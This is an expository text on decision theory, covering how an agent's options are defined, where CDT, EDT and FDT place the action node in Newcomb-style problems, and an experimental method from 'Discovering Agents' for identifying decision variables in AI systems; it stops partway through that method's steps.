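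Such a description can be far from advice, as the abstract's example shows. Someone from a disadvantaged background may imagine becoming a doctor and still not have it as an option, because she doesn't regard it as feasible for a person like her. If she believes that deciding to become one would be ineffective, then on Bratman's view she can't make that decision, and it isn't an option for her on Hedden's theory either. She would not be irrational to settle for something else, however good her chances really were. Hedden can still criticise her belief if she had poor grounds for it.

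## Options the agent cannot fully describe

Suppose you come across a shrub and consider eating one of its berries. It is a blueberry bush, but for all you know it is a tutsan, whose berries are poisonous. Schwarz uses this case to show how much depends on the way an option is described. "Eat a blueberry" and "eat a berry from this shrub" are both true descriptions of what you would do. Suppose that eating a blueberry is worth 1 to you, poisoning is worth −100 and walking on is worth 0, and that your credence in the tutsan is 0.3. "Eat a blueberry" scores 1, since blueberries aren't poisonous, so it is better than walking on. "Eat a berry from this shrub" scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−100) = −29.3, so it is worse than walking on. The scores differ because the first description includes a fact you don't know, that the berry is a blueberry.

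### Four conditions on a list of options

Schwarz begins with what it means for an agent to be able to do something. A hiker at a junction differs from someone who has fallen out of a helicopter because the hiker's beliefs and desires affect where she goes next. They do so by causing a decision, an internal state that in turn causes the act. A decision is *available* if some possible variation of her beliefs and desires would lead to it, and she can make a proposition true if some available decision would make it true.

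This doesn't require indeterminism, so it offers an answer to the question that Soares and Fallenstein set aside, of what else a deterministic procedure could have done. It could have done whatever it would have done with different beliefs or goals. Schwarz admits that this answer is a little vague. For example, it is unclear whether someone with a severe fear of spiders could have wanted to touch one, in the relevant sense of "could".

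He then proposes several conditions on options, of which four matter most here:

- *Ability*: a proposition is an option only if the agent can make it true. "Eat a tutsan berry from this shrub" is not an option, because the shrub is in fact a blueberry and no decision of yours would change that.
- *Cover*: for every proposition the agent can make true, there is an option that would lead to its truth if she chose it. You can walk on, so the list needs an option that would result in your walking on. You can also eat a blueberry, but "eat a berry from this shrub" already takes care of that, because choosing it would in fact lead to your eating one.
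- *Maximality*: a proposition is an option only if no other option entails it. If "eat a berry from this shrub" is on the list, "eat something" is not. The vaguer description would also fit eating a cracker from your bag.
- *Deliberational Certainty*: a proposition is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it merely by making a decision. No decision could make you certain that you will eat a blueberry, so "eat a blueberry" is not an option.

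The last condition comes from standard models of deliberation, in which an agent who chooses an option becomes certain of it. If you know you can raise your arm and you decide to, you don't have to watch the arm to find out whether it will go up.

Deliberational Certainty is stricter than a requirement, like Mullen's, that the agent be certain she can perform the option. Suppose you have a blueberry and a tutsan berry and can't tell which is which. You may be certain that one of your available decisions would lead you to eat the blueberry, so on Schwarz's reading of "can" you are certain that you can eat it. "Eat the blueberry" would then score 1, although picking a berry at random scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5. Deliberational Certainty excludes "eat the blueberry" because no decision would make you certain that you had picked the blueberry.

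### The marksman

Schwarz claims that these conditions are plausible and fit together well, but he doesn't claim to prove them. They are hard to satisfy jointly. His main example comes from a 1968 paper by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. An experienced marksman aims at a distant target and adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. In effect, he chooses among thousands of combinations of torques in his joints, although he doesn't think of it that way and couldn't name any of them.

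Cover requires the list of options to distinguish all of these combinations. "He shoots at the target" fits too many of them. "He sets his joint torques to such-and-such values" would be specific enough, but he could never become certain of it by making a decision, since he wouldn't know which values he had chosen. "He decides to set his torques to such-and-such values" doesn't work either, because if someone offered him a prize for deciding on one particular combination, he would count as irrational for failing to win it.

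Schwarz argues that the marksman controls much more than whether to aim at the target, although not every aspect of his movements is voluntary. The marksman points the rifle in one direction rather than the opposite one because of what he wants and believes. Schwarz therefore rejects the view that the marksman chooses only to aim and that some process outside his control determines his posture.

Schwarz calls this the *cover problem*. Options must distinguish each available act from every other without including anything the agent is unsure of.

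The *evidence problem* arises even with only two options. Deliberational Certainty requires the agent to become completely certain of some proposition about the world, and it is unclear what could justify this. Someone who decides to turn left may have misleading evidence that she will not turn left, or even that she has not really made the decision. If she were completely certain of the proposition anyway, she should be willing to bet her life on it, which seems irrational.

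The *ability problem* is that the Ability condition conflicts with the idea that decision theory should evaluate choices from the agent's own perspective. What an agent can make true depends on facts outside her mind, and she may be wrong about them. Schwarz thinks that treating options as decisions solves none of the three problems, because an agent may also be wrong about what she has decided or can decide.

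### Choosing as a gamble

Jeffrey had noticed a similar difficulty about perception. On the classical account, someone who learns from experience becomes certain of an evidence proposition and conditions on it, but people can rarely state such a proposition. As Jeffrey remarks in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, "The senses are not telegraph lines". In *Decision*, he recalls seeing a man on Broadway who turned out to be David Dinkins, then mayor of New York. There were police and cameramen, the man shook hands, and someone gave out badges. By the end Jeffrey and his wife had no doubt who it was, but they could not have described the sensations that convinced them, and it was still possible that everyone there was an actor.

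His alternative, now known as Jeffrey conditionalization, allows an experience to change the probabilities of several propositions without making any of them certain. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be propositions exactly one of which is true. If P is the agent's probability function before the experience and Q is the one after it, then for any proposition A

Q(A) = Σᵢ Q(Eᵢ) · P(A | Eᵢ)

Suppose you are 50–50 on whether the shrub is a blueberry or a tutsan, and a glimpse in poor light raises your credence in the blueberry to 0.7. You think the fruit is sweet with probability 0.9 if it is a blueberry and 0.1 if it is a tutsan. Your credence that it is sweet then rises from 0.5 to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The rule assumes that the glimpse does not change the two conditional probabilities. If the glimpse made you certain that the shrub was a blueberry, the rule would reduce to ordinary conditioning.

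Jeffrey treated choice in the same way in the section of *The Logic of Decision* titled "Probabilistic Acts; Trying". For him, choosing means assigning probabilities to a set of possible performances, and the option is that assignment. When you decide to eat a berry, you might assign a probability of 0.69 to eating a blueberry, 0.3 to eating a tutsan berry and 0.01 to something preventing you from eating at all. The marksman can distinguish two postures by how likely each is to put the bullet in the centre of the target, without being certain of any description of either. In *Decision*, Jeffrey says that when we call a definite act an option, we are using shorthand for a gamble in which that act has a probability near 1.

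Schwarz thinks there is "something deeply right" about this, but he raises two objections. The minor one is that expected utility needs a new definition, since an option is no longer a proposition whose consequences one can look up. The more serious one is that Jeffrey doesn't explain how the acts an agent can perform determine which gambles are open to her.

Schwarz illustrates the problem with a robot. When the robot's decision module finds that moving left would be useful, it sends a command to the motors. The command may fail because the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way. If the robot gives these obstacles a total probability of 0.2, its option should be to move left with probability 0.8 and stay in place with probability 0.2. The problem is how the decision module can work out that sending the command amounts to taking this gamble.

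A programmer could write in a formula. Suppose the command always works on a dry floor with no wall, works half the time on a slippery floor with no wall, and never works if there is a wall. The probability of moving left is then

Cr(no wall and dry) + 0.5 · Cr(no wall and slippery)

With credences of 0.7 in a dry floor and no wall, 0.2 in a slippery floor and no wall, and 0.1 in a wall, the formula gives 0.8. If the robot learns of a spill and the first two credences change to 0.1 and 0.8, the result falls to 0.5. But if someone then fits tyres that grip wet floors, the formula still gives 0.5. Schwarz wants a robot that can revise its view of when the command works.

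Jeffrey's account of perception has a similar gap. The blog post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* considers someone looking at a green tablecloth. If she knows that it is green but not how the room is lit, the experience may directly change only her beliefs about the lighting. That would not be so if she knew the lighting but was unsure of the colour. The probabilities that an experience changes therefore depend on her prior beliefs.

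### Labels for decisions

Schwarz's solution is to add new elements to the domain of the agent's probability function, one for each available decision X. He calls each new element, X\*, a "virtual" option proposition. X is a control state, an internal state whose function is to control behaviour in line with the agent's beliefs and desires. In the robot, X is a motor command, which is an electrical signal. X\* labels this signal and could be an arbitrary tag such as "X". It does not describe the signal, the resulting movement or an intention to move. X\* is connected to X only causally, by a mechanism that reliably produces X whenever the agent chooses X\*.

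A label neither entails nor follows from any ordinary proposition about walls, floors or arms. The robot links labels to consequences through conditional probabilities. For example, it may have a probability of 0.9 for moving left conditional on L\*, the label for one of its commands. Labels have no value in themselves, so the robot needs these probabilities to compare L\* with its other options.

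The robot can also learn the probabilities. When it chooses L\*, it becomes certain of L\*, and shortly afterwards it observes whether it has moved. Suppose it starts by treating every success rate on slippery floors as equally likely, so it expects success with probability 0.5. If it then moves left in nine out of ten attempts with the new tyres, its probability of success on the next attempt rises to (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.83. After a spill like the one above, it would then expect L\* to move it left with probability 0.1 + 0.83 × 0.8, or about 0.77, instead of 0.5. Schwarz notes that AI researchers already represent options in roughly this way, with a "transition model" that gives the probability of each new state after a given command in a given state.

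Labels also determine Jeffrey's gambles, as long as one picks the right set of performances. Suppose only a glass wall could stop the robot, its credence in the wall is 0.2, and it is 50–50 on whether it will send the command or stay idle. Its credence that it will stay in place is then 0.6, and its credence in the wall given that it stays is one third. If choosing to move meant applying Jeffrey's rule with probability 0.8 for "moves left" and 0.2 for "stays in place", its credence in the wall would fall to 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.07. The robot would be treating its decision to move as evidence that the way was clear. If it regards L\* as independent of the wall, conditioning on L\* leaves that credence at 0.2. To get the same result from Jeffrey's rule, one has to split "stays in place" into being blocked and staying idle.

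The cover problem disappears because each of the marksman's available decisions gets its own label. The evidence problem also disappears, because the only proposition he becomes certain of by choosing is a label, and a label is not a way the world might be. Maximality holds because no label entails another. In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) similarly proposes that perceptual experiences make people certain only of "imaginary" propositions.

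Schwarz also suggests replacing the "present acts" in Lewis's dependency hypotheses with labels. A hypothesis can then specify which outcome would follow from choosing each label. This works directly only if the agent's choice and the state together determine the outcome. Schwarz calls his remarks on the subject impressionistic.

It does seem to help with the woman who is 99 percent sure that she is not an armless brain in a vat, and for whom Lewis's sum was undefined. She could choose the label for the decision that normally raises an arm even if she were a brain in a vat. If she loses 1 unit of utility only when an arm goes up, that label scores 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10.99. The label for leaving the arm down scores −10, so she has no reason to raise her arm.

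### Objections to the labels

The ability problem is harder to solve. As with the demons in the previous section, Schwarz has to restrict the theory to agents with full control over their decisions. He worries that he may also have to exclude agents who merely *suspect* that a demon will strike them down if they are about to decide to turn left. The calculation assumes that the decision is made, so it leaves out this danger, as it did for Mullen's Brenda.

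On Schwarz's model, a label does not fix this, because choosing the label brings about the decision, which the demon prevents. The agent can consistently assign a high probability to a strike conditional on the label for turning left, but the label would have to stand for something earlier than the decision, such as being about to decide.

Critics complain that we can't simply invent propositions. Schwarz replies that the invented items need not be called propositions, as long as the agent's probability function assigns them numbers. One could also reserve the term "credence" for the part of the function that concerns the world. He denies that decision tables should list meaningless symbols. "Eat a berry from the shrub" is normally good enough, and where failure is a serious possibility, one can write "decide to eat a berry".

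The problem is worse for economists, because many of them derive an agent's utilities from her stable dispositions to choose. People don't have stable dispositions to choose a label, just as they don't have a stable disposition to say "yes". Their answer depends on whether they are offered cake or mud. Schwarz concedes this, but points out that economists also need a way to translate concrete acts into functions from states to outcomes, and that an agent's beliefs about the labels could provide one.

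Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, agrees with Schwarz that Jeffrey failed to explain how agents identify their options, but starts from principles that conflict with Schwarz's proposal. He wants a model of an agent who regards herself as part of nature, and requires it to contain only what she considers genuinely possible. This requirement seems to rule out labels that are not ways the world might be.

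Herrmann himself proposes that, roughly, an agent takes herself to control a set of alternatives if their probabilities track how desirable she finds them. If a rising wind makes it more desirable for the marksman to aim further left, it also becomes more probable that he will. Sunshine doesn't become more probable when he finds it more desirable, so he doesn't take himself to control the weather. This proposal avoids extra propositions, but the alternatives are again ordinary propositions, and the marksman would still need thousands of them.

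### A machine with named registers

A robot's designer can easily supply labels. If the robot's program controls a motor by writing a number from 0 to 255 into an output register, a small memory cell that the motor circuit reads, the designer can create 256 labels, one for each number. Two such registers give 65,536 combinations. The robot doesn't need a description of any of them, because it can learn by trial what tends to follow each.

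The designer also has to check which values are available in Schwarz's sense. If the program replaces every value above 200 with 200, no change in the robot's beliefs or goals would put 230 in the register, so a label for 230 would violate the Ability condition.

It is less clear which physical event a label stands for. Choosing L\* leads, through a reliable mechanism, to a result in the decision module, a number in the register, a voltage in the motor circuit and a current in the motor, so Schwarz's causal condition doesn't single out one of these events. He also requires the control state to be the point where beliefs and desires pass into action, but he admits that humans seem to have a hierarchy of control systems and no single such point. He idealises the hierarchy away and takes the final motor commands as the output. A robot can have a hierarchy too, with a planner that chooses a destination,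 a controller that works out a path and a circuit that drives the wheels.

As long as these events always occur together, the robot can learn what follows L\* without knowing which of them it stands for. But applying CDT also requires asking what would have happened if the robot had chosen differently, and the answer may depend on which event L\* stands for. Suppose a second robot has the same program. If L\* stands for the number in the first robot's register, changing it would not move the second robot. If L\* stands for the result of the program they share, changing it might move both.

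## Intervening on the output, the circuitry or the computation

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, raises the same difficulty as the two robots. The predictor puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she expects the agent to leave the 1,000 dollars in the other box, but the usual story doesn't explain how she predicts this. Suppose the agent is a robot whose circuitry she scanned last night, and such scans let her predict correctly 99 percent of the time. The circuitry is then a cause of both her prediction and the robot's movement this morning. Whether CDT recommends one box or two depends on whether the action node is the movement or the circuitry.

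### Three agents

Anna Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, describes three agents that all use Pearl's method and differ only in the node they set.

The first agent intervenes on its action, which cuts the arrow from the circuitry to the action. As in Lewis's sum, taking both boxes is then worth 1,000 dollars more than taking one, whatever the prediction, so the agent takes both. As far as Salamon can see, this agent simply follows CDT.

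The second agent intervenes on what she calls its "innards", the physical circuitry between its sensors and its outputs. It chooses among states of this circuitry, and the chosen state determines its action. Setting the circuitry to a one-boxing state also affects the result of the predictor's scan, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, the same as under EDT, so the agent takes one box. With these prizes, it would do so even if the scans were right only 51 percent of the time.

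EDT reaches these figures for a different reason. Suppose the predictor only looks up which factory made the robot, without scanning it, because robots from one factory nearly always take one box. If the robot doesn't know its own origin, EDT still recommends one box, since taking one box is good evidence that the robot came from that factory. An intervention on the circuitry cuts the arrow from the factory, so the second agent now takes both boxes. To get one-boxing from an intervention here, one would have to move the action node further upstream, to the factory, and few people would call the robot's origin its choice.

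The third agent intervenes on the output of the algorithm it runs. This node stands for the result of an abstract computation, like the sum of two numbers, not a physical event. Arrows run from it to the robot's movement (as long as the hardware works), to the conclusions of anyone who predicts the robot by working through the same algorithm, and to the choices of other machines that run it. If the predictor uses her scan to work through the algorithm, the third agent gets the same figures as the second and takes one box.

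### A copy out of reach

Salamon uses a prisoner's dilemma to distinguish the second agent from the third. The agent and a distant machine choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. The machine has never scanned the agent but may be running the same algorithm. In the version with Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

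The second agent can set only its own circuitry, which has no effect on the other machine. Defecting is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever the other machine does, so the agent defects.

For the third agent, let r be its credence that the other machine runs the same algorithm, and let c be the probability that the machine cooperates if it runs a different one. The expected payoffs are

cooperating: r × 1,000,000 + (1 − r) × c × 1,000,000

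defecting: 1,000 + (1 − r) × c × 1,000,000

Salamon requires only that a match be sufficiently likely, and with these prizes the third agent cooperates whenever r is above 0.001. Much can therefore depend on whether two machines count as running the same algorithm.

### The case for the action

The orthodox argument for the first agent is that the robot decides this morning, when the opaque box is already full or empty. It can choose how to move its arm, but not what the predictor found last night.

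Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, gives a more formal reason to treat acts as uncaused. He argues that a decision model should contain only what the agent uses in deciding. She may well be able to predict her own act, but that prediction follows from her intention and plays no part in forming it, so the model should assign no probabilities to the acts she is still choosing among. In a causal graph, a variable with causes needs a probability for each of its values given those causes, so acts without probabilities have no arrows leading into them. On Spohn's reading, Pearl reaches the same result by imagining an observer who becomes an agent. As an observer, she sees the act as the effect of earlier events. When she gains control of it, she cuts the arrows from those events and replaces them as the act's cause.

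Another advantage of intervening on actions is that one could measure the effects. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a randomised trial in which an experimenter finds agents similar to oneself, assigns them actions at random and records how they fare. The experimenter must be outside the system, so that no predictor can foresee the assignments.

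The familiar objection to two-boxing is that one-boxers usually leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Lewis replied that the predictor rewards irrationality. Spohn had accepted that answer since 1976 but later came to think it "self-pitying", and looked for a way to justify taking one box without giving up CDT.

### The decision as a common cause

Spohn starts from Kavka's toxin puzzle. In his version, a brain scanner checks at midnight whether you intend to drink the toxin at noon the next day, and you win 10,000 dollars if you intend to. If you put off deciding until noon, the scan is over and you have no reason to drink. But if you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Since 10,000 dollars outweighs a few hours of sickness, you should decide to drink, and the next day you carry out the decision without reconsidering it.

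An ordinary decision graph contains the act and its surroundings but not the decision. Spohn's "reflexive decision graph" adds a node for the whole decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to both the act and the prediction.

The philosopher Ellery Eells had earlier drawn a similar graph, in which some unknown factor causes both the decision and the prediction. In his graph, an agent who knows her own decision situation learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause.

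To get a recommendation, Spohn turns the reflexive graph back into an ordinary one. He first deletes the decision node. The act and the prediction are still correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. Normally this arrow would follow the order of time and run from the prediction to the act. But the next step cuts all arrows into the act, which would remove this one and lead to two-boxing. Spohn therefore draws it from the act to the prediction. He insists that the arrow represents only what remains of the common cause, not backward causation. Setting the act to one-boxing then makes a matching prediction 99 percent likely, and the expected payoffs are again 990,000 dollars for one-boxing and 11,000 dollars for two-boxing.

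Much depends on the direction of that arrow. Spohn argues that a decision might also have side effects later than the act, that the arrows to these would remain as normal, and that timing alone should make no difference. A two-boxer could agree about timing but conclude that perhaps neither arrow should remain, since the full graph shows that the act causes neither the early side effects nor the late ones.

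Spohn himself sees a different weakness. Newcomb's agent seems to start deliberating only when the boxes are in front of her, and a decision made then can't have influenced an earlier prediction. He answers that a rational agent was already committed to one-boxing and only discovers this by deliberating, just as people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever thinking about it. He admits that this sounds strange, but it is easier to accept for the robot, since the scan could have detected a standing commitment in its circuitry. However, such a commitment doesn't cause a distant copy to do anything, so Spohn's agent would defect in the prisoner's dilemma, like Salamon's second agent.

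### The case for the computation

The third placement is the basis of functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement for CDT. A follower of FDT asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. She uses Pearl's do operation, but applies it to a node for the output of that procedure when its inputs are her model of the world and her observations.

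The theory relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same sum. The calculators' colours don't depend on each other in this way, even if both happen to be pink, so we would learn nothing about one by painting the other green. A good predictor is related to the agent as one calculator is to the other. On this view, imagining that the agent takes two boxes while the prediction stays the same is like imagining that one calculator displays 3159 although the sum is still 7336.

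Yudkowsky and Soares also offer an argument from precommitment. Before the prediction, a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to take one box. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A follower of CDT would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that would not protect her. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that predictors and lesions differ in a way that matters for choice, because the predictor works out what the agent's procedure will produce, whereas the lesion computes nothing. FDT therefore recommends taking one box and smoking.

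The first half of this argument doesn't show that intervening on the computation is better than intervening on the circuitry. An agent that intervenes on its circuitry would also approve of binding itself before a scan, because doing so changes what the scan will find. The distant copy is a better test, and there the case for intervening on the computation rests on the claim that two machines with no causal contact can depend on the same computation.

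### Sorting theories by their nodes

MacDermott and colleagues use these differences to classify decision theories. In their graphs, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences both the decision and how the prediction is made.

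EDT conditions on the decision, which is evidence about the rule and so about the prediction. CDT intervenes on the decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule and removes that evidence. FDT, as they define it, intervenes on the rule itself and doesn't condition on what the agent has observed.

An intervention on the rule can also be physical or logical. Suppose the agent and its twin have the same source code, which each machine translates into a program it can run. A physical intervention changes the translated program on the agent's machine only, whereas a logical intervention changes how the code translates on every machine, including the twin's. FDT uses logical interventions. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish six theories by whether the agent conditions, intervenes physically or intervenes logically, and by whether it selects a decision in light of its observations ("updateful")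 or selects a rule without conditioning on them ("updateless"). The table gives the choice under each theory in Newcomb's problem, a variant in which both boxes are transparent, and a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same code.

| Theory | What the agent does to which node | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | conditions on the decision | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
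| CDT | intervenes physically on the decision | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | intervenes logically on the decision | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | conditions on the rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | intervenes physically on the rule | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | intervenes logically on the rule | one box | one box | cooperate |

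FDT departs from CDT in two ways that one could adopt separately. It intervenes on the rule instead of the decision, and the intervention is logical instead of causal. The first change is enough for one-boxing and requires no new kind of causation. An experimenter could even estimate the effects by assigning rules at random instead of actions. Updateless CDT makes only this change, and it agrees with Salamon's second agent in the first and last columns. Only cooperation with the twin requires a logical intervention (or conditioning, as in EDT).

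Nobody has described a comparable experiment for logical interventions. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem" because its followers cannot yet find out what they need to know, even in principle. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no one has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and they describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

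### Supposing that a computation had a different result

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) objects that the theory requires the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. If a function gives "one box" for a certain input, it could not have given "two boxes" for that input, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 3159.

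He doubts there is a good way to reason from such a supposition. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the function gave "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars. If the agent instead adds the false supposition while still believing elementary arithmetic, her degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, because the arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. It is also unclear what else to hold fixed. If supposing a different output for this problem may change the function's output for other problems, the agent could choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

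Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. Either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory, but they don't know which. An agent who hasn't finished deliberating similarly doesn't know what her procedure will produce, so the comparison helps her until she works that out. She still needs another way to decide which arrows to draw from the procedure to the rest of the world.

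Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem" instead. This is an ordinary proposition that could be true or false, but it is about only one agent. Supposing it would bring the theory closer to intervening on the circuitry, and it isn't obvious that the distant copy would then also choose A.

Schwarz also rejects the charge that CDT itself requires impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a follower of CDT imagines her act changing while the output of her decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine that your decision function outputs one-boxing. The prediction stays the same, which is not contradictory because predictors can be wrong.

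An intervention that changes too many agents' choices can lead to a bad recommendation, as one of his cases shows. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed, and he thinks his father followed FDT when facing the same choice. Suppose that never existing is worth 0 to him, a miserable life 10 and a happy one 50, and that he would have had a 0.9 probability of never existing if FDT recommended against having children. Under FDT, not having children then scores 0.1 × 50 = 5 and having them scores 10, so FDT recommends having them. Under CDT, not having children scores 50 and having them scores 10, so CDT recommends not having them. Intervening on the man's own circuitry, the second placement, also avoids the problem because it has no effect on his father.

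A reader objected that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor reasoned the same way, and Schwarz answered that he had assumed only a probable match. A defender of FDT might also deny that father and son faced the same problem, since they had different evidence. But then she needs to explain how similar two problems must be to count as the same.

Schwarz would rather produce cooperation by changing what agents care about. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma above valued the other's winnings as much as her own, cooperating with a cooperator would be worth 2,000,000, compared with 1,001,000 for defecting. Against a defector, cooperating would be worth 1,001,000, compared with 2,000 for defecting. CDT then recommends cooperation without moving the action node. This works only for agents who care about others in this way, so it doesn't settle what a selfish agent should do.

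### Which computation does a machine run?

Another objection, raised by the philosopher William MacAskill in 2019, is that the physical facts about a process may not settle which function it implements. Suppose, for example, that a logic gate's output voltage is high when both input voltages are high, and low otherwise. If high voltage means 1 and low voltage means 0, the gate computes "and". If high means 0 and low means 1, the same gate computes "or". The gate's physical properties don't make either reading the correct one. If the same is true of robots and predictors, there may be no fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, and so no fact about what an intervention on that algorithm would change.

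Some commenters on Salamon's essay had similar doubts. One asked where an algorithm shared by the agent and the predictor is supposed to exist. Another said that appealing to a shared algorithm is like explaining the likeness of two plants by saying that both are instances of an ideal plant. He proposed comparing the two physical processes directly, and added that one often can't establish whether two programs give the same results for all inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations are, and say they mention computations only to simplify the exposition.

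Relabelling may do little harm. Two gates of the same type produce the same voltage from the same inputs whether we call them "and" gates or "or" gates, and an agent needs only this regularity to predict what its copy will do. Partial similarity causes more trouble, because if the other machine runs an older version of the program, or the same program with slightly different goals, someone has to decide whether it computes the same function. The third agent's choice can depend on the answer, since a credence in a match of just over one in a thousand was enough to make it cooperate.

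Physical action nodes also have to be chosen. "The robot takes one box" covers countless arrangements of particles, and someone has to say which of them count and where the circuitry ends and the rest of the robot begins. In the clinic example, the booking and the operation were both physical events, and the advice depended on which one was treated as the action. But once someone has chosen a physical event, finding its effects is an ordinary causal problem, which experiments can help to solve. Someone who has chosen a computation must still say which physical events depend on it, and MacAskill's objection applies to this further step.

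### A test for whether a world runs a program

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to replace the appeal to interpretation with a mathematical test. Her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, starts from hypotheses that cover both the outputs of programs and the physical state of the world. "Infra-Bayesian" means that an agent may hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prepares for the worst of them. The theory needs this because an agent already certain of a program's output has no use for evidence about it. Kosoy's example is asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, where the answer would always be yes.

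The test is based on the idea that a world runs a program to the extent that its physical state carries information about the program's output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two probabilities differ by 0.7. In this simple case, with no other information about the output, the theory implies that the probability that the world is *not* running the program is at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the lamp were equally likely to be on in both cases, it would be no evidence that the program was running. Swapping the meanings of "on" and "off" gives the same result, so the kind of relabelling that affected the logic gate makes no difference here.

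An agent could use the test to find itself in the world by working out on which inputs the world runs the agent's source code. Nobody would need to mark the agent's inputs and outputs in advance. But the link between the program and the lamp is part of the hypothesis, so the agent still needs a reason to favour one hypothesis over another. Kosoy relies on a preference for simple hypotheses, and describes finding the ultimate version of that preference as a big open problem.

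The test also cannot establish that a world isn't running a program, only that it is, because a closer look at the physics might reveal further computations. Agents of this kind can therefore never consider a world worse for running more programs. They must regard the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome, and a selfish agent can never regard an extra copy of itself as bad. Humans, however, can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy regards this conflict as the strongest objection to her theory, and says that every solution she knows of means accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

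## Finding the decision variable by experiment

Arguments for placing the action node at a robot's movement, its circuitry or its computation mostly appeal to what an agent controls. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose an experiment instead in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They wanted to predict what an AI system would have an incentive to do. Such predictions start from a causal graph in which somebody has labeled some variables as decisions and others as utilities, often without much justification. Mislabeling a variable can lead to a wrong conclusion about whether the system is safe.

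Kenton and colleagues informally define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier defined agents as systems whose behaviour one can describe more briefly by citing an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition depends only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. It also fails for very simple agents, because a single choice between left and right is too short to compress.

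### A second variable for every rule

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Arrows run from D to X and from X to U.

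If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3. More generally, let p be the probability that the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. Going right is then better than going left by

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

So the best choice switches to left if the cheese is usually on the left or the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way. If both are true, going right is best again.

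An ordinary causal graph doesn't show this, because p and q are not variables in it. Kenton and colleagues therefore use a mechanised causal graph, which is also used to classify decision theories. In this kind of graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable for its mechanism, or rule. X's rule is how slippery the ice is, U's rule is where the cheese tends to be, and D's rule is the mouse's policy. An arrow from one rule to another means that changing the first would change the second. In the example, X's rule and U's rule each have an arrow to D's rule.

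Intervening on a variable differs from intervening on its rule. To intervene on X, an experimenter picks up the mouse on one occasion and puts it in the right-hand square, so the mouse has no chance to adapt. To intervene on X's rule, she changes the ice for every trial and waits until the mouse's behaviour settles. She then estimates the mouse's policy by watching many more trials.

### From interventions to labels

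The procedure assumes that the experimenter can intervene on every variable and every rule. It then has four steps:

1. Pick two variables, counting rules as variables, and hold all the others fixed by intervention. Set one of the two to different values and see whether the probabilities of the other change. If they do under some setting of the rest, draw an arrow. Do this for every pair in both directions, which makes 30 tests for the mouse's six variables.
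2. Check that each ordinary variable depends on exactly one rule. If it doesn't, the graph is not a mechanised causal graph and the procedure stops.
3. Test each arrow between two rules to see whether it is terminal. Roughly, a terminal arrow shows that a system cares about something for its own sake.
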